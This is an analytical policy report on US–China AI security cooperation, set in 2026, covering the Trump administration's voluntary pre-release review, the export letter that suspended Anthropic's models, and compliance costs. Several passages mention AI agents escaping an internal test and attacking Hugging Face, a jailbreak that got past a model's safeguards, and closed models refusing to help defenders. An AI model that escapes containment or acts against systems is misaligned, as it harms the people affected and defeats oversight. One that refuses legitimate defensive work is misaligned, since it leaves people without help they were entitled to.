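# Can the United States Cooperate with China on AI Security Without Slowing Its Own AI Industry?

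## What the question asks, and why it arose in 2026

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and to set up a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed an alert system to Chinese officials on 20 September, during trade talks in Manhattan. He offered it as a communication channel rather than anything like a treaty, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 22 September President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (Xinhua, 2026) quotes him as saying, "I'm not going to stifle growth." On 24 September, shortly before meeting Chinese President Xi Jinping at the White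 House, Trump posted that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is". He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice.

Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, took this as an early sign that the administration's public posture and private diplomacy did not fully match. The two may be easier to reconcile than that suggests, because a line for passing warnings puts no duty on any American company. A president can propose one and refuse new rules in the same week. Other kinds of cooperation would require much more of American developers and could conflict with a policy of refusing new rules.

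### Forms of cooperation

AI security cooperation means steps that two governments take together to reduce dangers from AI that threaten both. Joint research and trade in AI products fall outside it. From lightest to heaviest, it ranges over:

- incident warnings, in which one government tells the other that an AI system has caused serious harm or may be about to;
- exchange of testing methods, in which officials compare how they examine a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before its developer offers it to users (pre-release testing);
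- agreed limits, in which both governments undertake to forbid a use of AI or to hold back how capable AI systems become, usually with some form of verification, meaning a way for each to check that the other is keeping its word.

The September agreement covers warnings and a dialogue. Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The summit text published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs contains no limits on AI (*China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings*, 2026).

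### What "stifling innovation" can mean

The Trump administration favours light-touch regulation, with few binding duties on AI developers before release and a reliance on existing law and voluntary commitments. Trump's line about the Department of Justice is a short version of this policy. Defenders of the policy say that heavier rules would "stifle innovation", a phrase that covers at least three different harms.

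One is the cost of compliance. Testing a model, documenting the results and waiting for an official answer takes staff time and may delay the release. Roytburg observed that a few well-funded companies can most easily meet the extensive testing and verification requirements that OpenAI and Anthropic have been promoting. A rule could therefore keep smaller laboratories out while barely affecting the largest ones.

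Another is lost sales, mainly of chips. Export controls are rules that forbid sending listed goods, software or know-how to certain countries or buyers, or require a government licence to do so. A chipmaker that cannot sell to China has less revenue to spend on research for its next product.

Another possible harm is the loss of America's lead over China, which could happen even if American companies innovated as fast as ever, if Chinese companies went faster. Trump and Bessent seem to have mostly this harm in mind. In June Bessent told the Economic Club of New York that "the biggest risk to AI is China getting ahead of us". *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026) notes that he ranked this risk above safety and job losses. Bessent also argued that Beijing was willing to discuss AI only because the United States was ahead. If he is right, cooperation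 that eliminated the lead would also remove China's reason to cooperate.

The United States can share incident warnings with China without any domestic rule if it passes on only what its own agencies know or what companies volunteer. Legally requiring developers to report incidents would make the warnings more complete but would add some paperwork. The more plausible harm is to the US lead in AI, since a rival could learn something about a model from a warning that explains how it broke into a network. Officials can limit that harm by choosing what to disclose.

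Much the same is true of sharing testing methods. A government body can describe its own tests without any new law, and companies would face compliance costs only if Washington later made the tests compulsory. Sharing them also poses some risk to the US lead, because a good test for a dangerous ability includes a technique for drawing that ability out.

If the US government agrees to limit what its companies do, its promise is worth little unless something at home binds those companies. How much a limit would burden the industry depends on what it forbids. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested to the UN Security Council that governments begin with a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, which would forbid a service that no AI company wants to sell. A ceiling on capability would restrict the main product of every leading laboratory. It could cause both compliance costs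 and lost revenue, and it would threaten the leading country's advantage even if nobody cheated, because that country would have to stop at the ceiling while the other caught up.

None of these forms of cooperation requires a change in export controls, but chip controls could become part of a bargain. Roytburg listed looser chip controls among Xi's top requests for the summit, while US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said, in Stanciuc's account, that the New York talks excluded chip controls. If Washington did loosen them in exchange for Chinese promises on safety, American chipmakers would gain sales and American AI laboratories might lose part of their lead. The concession would help innovation in one sense and harm it in another, so it is better to say which sense is meant when using the word.

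### How large the American lead is

Estimates from 2026 of how far Chinese models trail American ones range from a couple of weeks to most of a year. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By that measure, American developers have since 2023 built every frontier model (a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at its time). Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests advanced models, examined one Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April and estimated that it was about eight months behind (CAISI, 2026).

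On 16 July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and several observers declared that America had lost its lead in AI. *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) reported that K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the evaluator Arena's tests of front-end coding. In Arena's broader text ranking, K3 placed above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at 40% lower cost. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks* (Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce) relayed the argument of a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. Moonshot's own results were more modest. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published, but Fable 5 on only 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026).

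Government testers found a wider gap in cyber skills. CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tested K3 on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models. On a second test, built from 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target. The leading models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The two agencies stressed in their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that the results, which cover only cyber skills, were preliminary. They had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure full ability.

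Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of roughly four to six months on public ones, but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. Another possible cause is distillation, or training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's technology, and The Decoder suggested that K3's weak cyber results fit the accusation. This is still conjecture, but a distilled model might well match the stronger one on ordinary tasks and fall short on the hardest.

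A lead of four to eight months seems the safest reading for mid-2026. The "couple of weeks" is hard to reconcile with the official cyber tests, and even those cover only models that the companies had released. Holding back every American frontier model for a month would use up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead if the delay stopped development as well as sales. But development need not stop, since a laboratory can keep training its next model while testers examine the last one.

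The American advantage is larger in compute, the processing power used to train and run models. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. It estimates that Qwen3-Max, released by the Chinese company Alibaba that September, took 1.5 × 10²⁵, about a thirtieth as many. Yet the two models scored within about two points of each other on Epoch's index. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored a few points higher than either, with roughly four times the compute of Qwen3-Max. Epoch labels all three compute estimates speculative. As rough figures, they suggest that more compute can give a developer a lead of months but does not guarantee one. This matters for how much the United States can expect to gain by withholding chips.

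Kimi K3 also matters because it is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its trained parameters, then run or alter it. Chinese companies now make the strongest such models, and Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average. Customers can choose them for price, so they compete with American laboratories for revenue. No government can recall them once they are released. UK AISI warned that the growing cyber skills of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", and K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the official tests. If American companies alone held back a dangerous ability, an open-weight model might make it publicly available within months. That is an argument against unilateral limits and for asking China to adopt the same ones.

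### The shared dangers, and the events of 2026

Both summit texts refer only to "risks and benefits", but three dangers dominate the discussion around them. The first is cyberattacks that an AI model helps to plan or carries out itself, which the American side reportedly meant to raise in September. The second is that a capable model could help a small group make a biological weapon. The third is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it. The two governments' public language is closest on this last danger. Xi said at the White House that AI must remain "always under human control", and Bessent spoke in November of keeping human judgment "firmly in command".

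Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to hold formal talks on AI. By July, former US officials were arguing that such talks would directly serve American security by giving Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). On that view, cooperation could even help protect the US lead in AI. Over the summer, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, later told the UN Security Council that closed American models had refused to help his team defend itself because their safeguards blocked the requests, so the team had used an open Chinese model instead. A UN scientific panel drew on the incident in a report warning of a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm, according to *Is it 'killer robots'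 or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026). In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said they were slowing their companies' AI development.

The talks came when China was close behind in AI and an accident had just shown what could go wrong. A narrow lead makes cooperation more useful but also harder. In ABC News's *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, said that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but value AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

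### Who decides

The White House, which sets American policy, has renamed AI "super intelligence." *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that a White House fact sheet announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both sides would use the new term, but the Chinese text calls it the AI Dialogue. The Treasury leads the talks. Bessent is responsible for the economic relationship with China and describes himself as one of the "point people" on AI policy, so AI is discussed alongside tariffs and farm goods.

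The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls on civilian and dual-use technology, including advanced chips, and so holds the main tool for slowing China down. CAISI, also part of the department, tests models, which makes it the natural American partner in any exchange of testing methods. Congress can turn voluntary commitments into legal duties or tighten export controls by statute, and a formal treaty would need the consent of two thirds of the Senate.

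The leading American AI laboratories are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman have asked governments for shared rules, but not everyone in the industry agrees. Nvidia, which designs the chips most of these laboratories depend on, has its own interest in the Chinese market. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended both the May and September summits.

Vice Premier He Lifeng leads the economic talks for China, with trade negotiator Li Chenggang. The commerce ministry announced on 24 September that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI. The foreign ministry published the summit's terms and speaks for Beijing on AI governance. Its spokesman Guo Jiakun said in May that the two countries needed to work together to promote AI's development and improve its governance.

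## US policy toward AI developers: few rules, with security exceptions

When Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025, federal rules placed few duties on AI developers, and he removed the main one that day by revoking Joe Biden's 2023 executive order. The order had required companies to tell the Commerce Department about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including the results of their safety tests. Three days later Trump signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which made "global AI dominance" the goal of US policy. It directed agencies to undo anything they had done under Biden's order that conflicted with that goal, and it called for an action plan within 180 days.

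The White House released the AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. The Commerce Department's *Artificial Intelligence* page describes it as a roadmap for winning a race, with three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The plan's advice on regulation is mostly to reduce it. Agencies should repeal rules that hinder AI and consider a state's AI laws when deciding where to send AI-related federal money. But the plan also made an early exception for security. It gave CAISI the job of testing frontier models for national-security risks in partnership with developers, an arrangement that depended on the companies' consent.

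In his order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Trump directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the state AI laws it considered onerous. States with listed laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order also called for a bill to override state AI laws, with exceptions for matters such as child safety. By June 2026 the Justice Department had joined xAI's lawsuit challenging Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

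### The administration's reasons

The administration mainly argues that American companies lead because the government leaves them alone. Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, credits the US lead to the industry's talent and to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The December order adds that fifty different sets of state rules are hard to comply with, especially for start-ups. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the Biden-era AI Safety Institute as CAISI in June 2025, he complained of past censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", ExecutiveGov reported.

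Trump's remark that the Justice Department is "our guardrail" has a basis in the June order, which directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The order cites existing statutes on identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud, and creates no new offence. The aim is to punish misuse rather than restrict the technology, which places no burden on developers before release.

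Prosecution works best against criminals within reach of an American court and does much less about hackers abroad. It also fits poorly with accidents like the one at Hugging Face, because the main computer-crime statute punishes people who break in knowingly or intentionally, and it may be hard to find such a person when an AI agent causes the breach. Prosecution also comes after the harm, which is a serious weakness if the harm is an epidemic. The same order sets up a way for officials to examine models before release, which suggests the administration accepts some of these limits.

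### What the June 2026 order asks of developers

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company offered it only to a handful of partners. The White House drafted an order on reviewing advanced models, but Trump postponed signing it in May because he was concerned that such a policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS News' *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days to review a model, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Some in the industry wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows up to 30.

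Under the order, a developer that thinks it is building a very capable model can ask the government whether it counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides after consulting other officials, using classified tests of cyber capabilities. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, not from the public release, as press accounts often say. If the partners then get several weeks with the model, officials could see it well over a month before the public does.

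Every step is formally voluntary. The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It also promises to protect developers' intellectual property and to limit what officials may disclose.

The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency then had 60 days to work out the details with other departments. They produced a seven-page framework dated 31 July, which the White House has refused to publish. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported its contents, citing people briefed by officials. The framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, and defines neither term clearly. During the review, the models stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them. Officials encouraged companies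 to submit models that were as close to finished as possible. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia are among the participants, according to an article on the site of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry.

The framework excludes open-weight models and explicitly states that it does not restrict them after release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quoted the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer as saying that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". Chinese laboratories have no reason to seek Washington's goodwill. As a result, the US government now examines models from the companies it most wants to win more closely than any others, although it has considered separate restrictions on the use of Chinese models.

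### How an export rule stopped a domestic release

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter to suspend access to its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, whether abroad or in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The two models share underlying technology, but Fable 5 has extra restrictions on biology and cybersecurity, which allowed the company to sell it to the public. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

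The two sides disagree about what went wrong. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way around Fable's safeguards (a "jailbreak") that made a cyberweapon workable. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only when it refused.

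In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said the letter had given no details of the security concern. The company had seen a demonstration in which someone asked the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. The model had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic argued that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, and that the government would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if it applied the same standard to every developer.

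The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell how dangerous the flaw was. Its dispute with Anthropic also makes its motives harder to judge. The Pentagon had been trying since early 2026 to label the company a "supply chain risk", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June letter.

The legal route is indirect. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein reconstructed it in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), since Commerce had not made its legal basis public:

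1. A 2018 statute lets BIS control exports of sensitive "technology", which includes information as well as goods.
2. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country.
3. BIS can impose a licence requirement on a company at once by sending it an "is informed" letter, without the public comment period that a new regulation normally needs. It had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

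The company could not tell which of its customers were foreigners, so the rule in effect applied to all of them. A developer that checked its users' nationality could have complied and kept serving most Americans, though it would still have lost the help of its foreign researchers.

Rozenshtein thinks the authority is plausible but has a weak point. Export law most clearly covers a model's weights, or trained parameters, but customers who use Fable over the internet never receive those. Commerce could argue instead that the model's answers are controlled technology when they would help someone build or use a cyberweapon. Just Security, a site on law and national security, notes that the debate centres on chips and weights and has largely left this question about outputs unaddressed. Even if that argument succeeded, a ban on all foreign use would go much further than a ban on dangerous answers.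 American regulators have not traditionally treated the remote use of software as an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

Anthropic and the department settled the matter before the end of the month. The company added new guardrails and classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous requests), according to Paubox, an email security company. Lutnick said the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, as Fortune (2026) reported. Customers regained access on 1 July, 19 days after losing it.

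By then OpenAI had come under similar but milder pressure, in the form of a request. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had asked for the limited release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said he had planned an open launch. The company also said it did not think such a process "should become the long-term default", according to the risk consultancy RANE (2026). On 8 July, 12 days after the limited release, the administration gave OpenAI the go-ahead for a broad launch.

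### Whether this amounts to licensing

Adam Conner, who heads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps amount to a licensing system, though no law establishes one. He made the case in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and again in October in Lawfare, in *The Many Open Questions*. In his view, the administration now acts as a licensing authority for frontier models because it sets standards for them, decides who may have them and says when their makers may sell them. He considers the framework voluntary "in name only" because the administration has also shown what can happen to a company that refuses a request. He worries most about abuse, since secret rules would let a president delay one company's model and approve a rival's.

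People with different politics share parts of this view. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, had warned in the spring that later administrations would use any regulatory choke point as a political tool. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* described the result as the worst version of licensing, because officials acted after release and without an agreed standard.

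When Trump signed the June order, the White House said in a social media post that it was not conducting oversight of AI models, as the law firm King & Spalding noted. In July an official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The America First Policy Institute, which is close to the administration, argues that the order merely standardises existing industry practice, since OpenAI already had a programme for giving trusted defenders early access.

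The administration has a sound legal point. A developer could ignore the framework and release a model without breaking any rule in the June order. A licensing requirement would need statutory authority, and the order cites none, as Just Security observed. But the order's disclaimer covers only its section on frontier models. It does not limit the export powers that Commerce used ten days later to impose a licence requirement on two models.

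The best evidence for Conner's view comes from a lawsuit. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued under the Freedom of Information Act for the framework and related records. The government withheld all 30 records it found but had to list them, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarised the list. The list includes 28 messages to AI laboratories, nearly all emails, identifying partners "cleared for pre-release access" to a covered model. The earliest is dated 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited release and five weeks before the framework existed, so officials were clearing a laboratory's customers before they had finished writing the rules for doing so.

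For the leading closed models, then, Conner's description is more accurate than the official one. "Licensing" may even understate the uncertainty, because a licence normally gives its holder some security. Anthropic let the US government test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch and still had to withdraw the model, so developers face a risk they cannot easily plan for. However, the restrictions of June and July each lasted less than three weeks and did not stop either company from developing its next model.

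### Congress and the states

Congress has not settled who may block a model, or on what grounds. Conner names two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of these problems. He wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, subject to public disclosure and court review. Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process. According to Pillsbury, a bipartisan draft from early June would create a federal framework for AI and temporarily suspend certain state AI laws. Several senators have written to the administration asking for details of the secret framework.

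An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so state laws still bind developers until Congress or a court overrides them. The most important is California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order. Those with revenue above $500 million a year must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. All covered developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Fines can reach $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, will require incident reports within 72 hours when it takes effect in 2027.

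Most leading American laboratories have their headquarters in California and have stayed there under SB 53, so in that limited sense a reporting duty can coexist with a fast-moving industry. The law defines an incident narrowly. A loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, so a break-in that only exposed data might go unreported.

### What Washington already learns from developers

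Since 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic have let CAISI test their models before release under voluntary agreements. *CAISI is becoming the frontier-model checkpoint* (2026), a blog post, reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026. The June framework adds access to the most capable closed models and the results of the NSA's classified cyber tests. Laboratories have also given the National Cyber Director, a White House official, confidential lists of their customers. A clearinghouse that opened in July collects software flaws found with the help of AI and coordinates repairs. California can forward its incident reports to the federal government. Officials can test any open-weight model, including a Chinese one, without asking its developer.

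Much of this information reaches people who deal with China. The June order puts the Treasury, which leads the AI talks with Beijing, in charge of forming the clearinghouse and names it among the framework's designers. In October the administration also planned to move three senior officials to the White House from the testing centre CAISI, which it had by then renamed CAISSI to match its new term "super intelligence", according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). By November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported.

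Washington could therefore warn Beijing about a flaw in widely used software, or about a dangerous ability in an open-weight model, without asking anything new of American companies. Details of a closed American model are harder to share. The June order promises developers confidentiality, and the government told Protect Democracy that releasing the withheld records could cause "grave damage to national security". Conner leaves open whether the framework rules out any sharing of models with foreign governments. Companies that hand over information voluntarily can also stop if they think it will reach a Chinese competitor or lead to a letter like the one Anthropic received.

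The largest gap is in reporting accidents inside the laboratories. The June order sets up access to finished or nearly finished models but has no provision for developers to report what goes wrong while they build and test them. To learn about these accidents, federal officials depend on what companies choose to tell them and what California passes along.

Acting on a warning is easier than obtaining one. If Chinese officials reported that attackers were using a closed American model, the Commerce Department could send the model's developer another "is informed" letter, which would take effect immediately and require no new law. In June it acted on a report that seems to have come from a single company. If the model were open-weight, a letter could at most stop further distribution.

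## Whether safety rules slow AI developers

Trump's refusal to add guardrails rests on the assumption that they would slow American companies down. Whether they would depends largely on the kind of rule. Publishing a safety plan takes some staff time, but waiting for official clearance can delay a product worth billions of dollars. The most careful statistical studies of regulation and innovation come from industries very different from frontier AI, and the cost estimates for AI are rough.

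### The case that rules slow developers

Opponents of AI safety laws usually begin with fixed costs. Writing a safety framework, keeping test records and hiring lawyers cost a small company nearly as much as a large one, so they take a bigger share of the small company's budget. New York's RAISE Act, as first drafted, would have required regular outside audits, yearly reviews of safety protocols and five years of record-keeping. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, complained that these duties overlapped. Even if a model had passed an audit, its developer would have broken the law by deploying it if the risk was "unreasonable".

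Safety rules can also burden developers with legal uncertainty. It is harder for a company to budget for what a court might later call unreasonable than for an audit. The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI development, argued that the problem was worst for developers of open models, who cannot foresee every use of a model anyone can download. It also warned that companies might move research out of New York or stop working with the state's universities.

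American developers also face competition from China. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). If American rules hold back American models, customers can turn to Chinese ones, and many in the open-weight market already have. Chinese models account for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face CEO*). In *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, Lambert and Xu (2026) feared that the next round of federal rules might restrict or even ban open models, perhaps by accident. An American ban would leave that market largely to Chinese companies.

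### The case that they need not

Supporters of safety laws say that competition puts careful companies at a disadvantage. A sponsor of RAISE argued in Transformer's *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom* that when one laboratory skips safety steps and reaches the market first, its rivals come under pressure to do the same. A minimum standard for all of them removes the reward for skipping those steps. OpenAI has asked for something similar. Its June 2026 blueprint, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) annotated, would write the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then override the states. A company that already meets those standards has its own reasons to want competitors to meet them, but it is unlikely to ask for rules it expects to cripple its research.

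Safety rules might also increase demand by building trust. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests that a national law could raise confidence in American technology abroad. This is plausible for cautious buyers such as banks and hospitals, but there is little evidence that it happens on a large scale. The popularity of Chinese open-weight models suggests that many developers care more about price and control than about safeguards.

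The argument from accidents has better support. *Clément Delangue tells UN Security Council open-source AI helps defenders* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July, OpenAI's agents escaped an internal test and took about 17,600 actions against Hugging Face's systems. By October, *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) was calling for legal oversight of research and testing inside the laboratories, because the summer's incidents had all involved unreleased models. Such oversight would be much more intrusive than requiring developers to publish a plan. An early rule on containing test agents might have prevented this demand.

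It might also have failed. The government forced Fable 5 off the market in June even though Anthropic had let it test the model before launch. Rules make accidents and sudden interventions less likely only if they address the right danger, and the state laws of 2025 mostly dealt with disasters far larger than the Hugging Face break-in.

### What happened in other industries

*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, by Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, studies French rules that take effect when a firm reaches 50 employees. The firm must then set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll and form a health and safety committee, among other duties. Since a successful invention tends to make a firm grow, a firm with 48 employees has a reason not to invent. An earlier draft of the study covered more than 150,000 firms from 1994 to 2007, according to ITIF (2021), a technology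 think tank.

The economists first compared firms of different sizes and found that the share that innovated, measured by patents, dropped sharply just below 50 employees. Because firms near that threshold might differ from others in some hidden way, the economists also examined how firms responded when demand grew in their export markets for reasons outside their control. Firms generally patented more, but those just under the threshold responded much less.

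To estimate the national effect from these patterns, Aghion and colleagues modeled how firms invest, grow and displace one another. They estimated that the regulation acts like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduces total innovation by about 5.7%, lowering annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. It reduced only incremental patents. Radical inventions were not discouraged because a firm that is going to cross the regulatory threshold anyway does better to cross it by a wide margin. But some studies cited in the paper found that laws protecting workers from dismissal encouraged innovation, and one found that they harmed radical innovation but not incremental innovation.

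Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) found a much larger effect from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. Their paper, *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. More than a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate of new launches fell by 47.2%. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year of launch fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps. Nobody can tell in advance which apps will succeed, so the drop in launches also reduced the number of successful apps. The economists estimated that consumers would eventually lose 32% of the benefit they got from apps.

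The study's weakness is that it had almost no unaffected apps for comparison, because GDPR covered any app with European users. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) offered another explanation for the disappearances. Google announced in December 2017 that it would require apps to support newer versions of Android, and in 2018 it began its first big purge of outdated apps. About 116,000 apps disappeared on one day in March, two months before GDPR applied. Apple's store, also subject to GDPR, shrank from 2.03 million apps to 1.96 million around the time the law began, in line with an existing downward trend.

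The Oxford criticism makes the figure of one third hard to accept as an effect of GDPR. It is less of a problem for a survey of 650 German app developers that Janßen and colleagues ran in October 2019. One in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in 11 had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey could only reach developers still in business, so it may understate the effect. GDPR probably removed many small apps, though far fewer than the headline figure.

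These findings apply only loosely to the five or so frontier laboratories. One person can build an app in a few months, and even a modest legal bill may exceed what the app will ever earn. A frontier laboratory has already committed hundreds of millions of dollars, and it cannot stay small to avoid a rule and still build frontier models. The French result is relevant mainly to companies approaching a threshold, and the app result to the many small firms that build products on large models. Neither study measured the effect of waiting for approval, which is the main worry about pre-release testing. GDPR also bound foreign companies that handled Europeans' data, whereas a purely American testing rule might not bind Chinese competitors.

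### What compliance costs

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) gives the lowest estimate of compliance costs for large models. The non-profit based it on the strictest draft then under negotiation for the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. For a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, it assumed that five extra people on San Francisco salaries would spend three months on evaluations, at a cost of about €360,000. Outside evaluators would cost another €100,000, and documentation and quality management €360,000. A larger model would take longer to evaluate, but total investment would grow much faster than compliance costs.

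| Model size (training operations) | Total investment | Compliance cost as share |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | €61 million | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ | €234 million | 0.42% |
| GPT-4 (about 2 × 10²⁵) | €457 million | 0.22% |
| 10²⁶ | €1,993 million | 0.07% |

The Future Society, which wanted stricter rules, used a method that somewhat understates their relative cost. It counted the full purchase price of the chips as a cost of a single model, although a laboratory reuses them for the next one. But the compliance cost of about €1 million is still only 2.4% of GPT-4's labour costs alone, which The Future Society put at €41 million. Training has also become more expensive since. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) estimates that training programmes for the current frontier cost hundreds of millions of dollars each and expects single training runs to pass $1 billion by 2027. Even if compliance cost ten times the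 estimate for the largest model, or €14 million, it would be a few percent of the cost of a current training programme.

Some estimates for smaller products are much higher. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) repeats a 2021 estimate that the AI Act could account for up to 17% of the cost of an AI system, and another that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some types. These figures concern AI systems in general, such as a program that screens job applicants. They are compatible with the low percentages for frontier models, because €400,000 is a very small part of a frontier laboratory's budget but a fifth of the budget of a start-up with €2 million.

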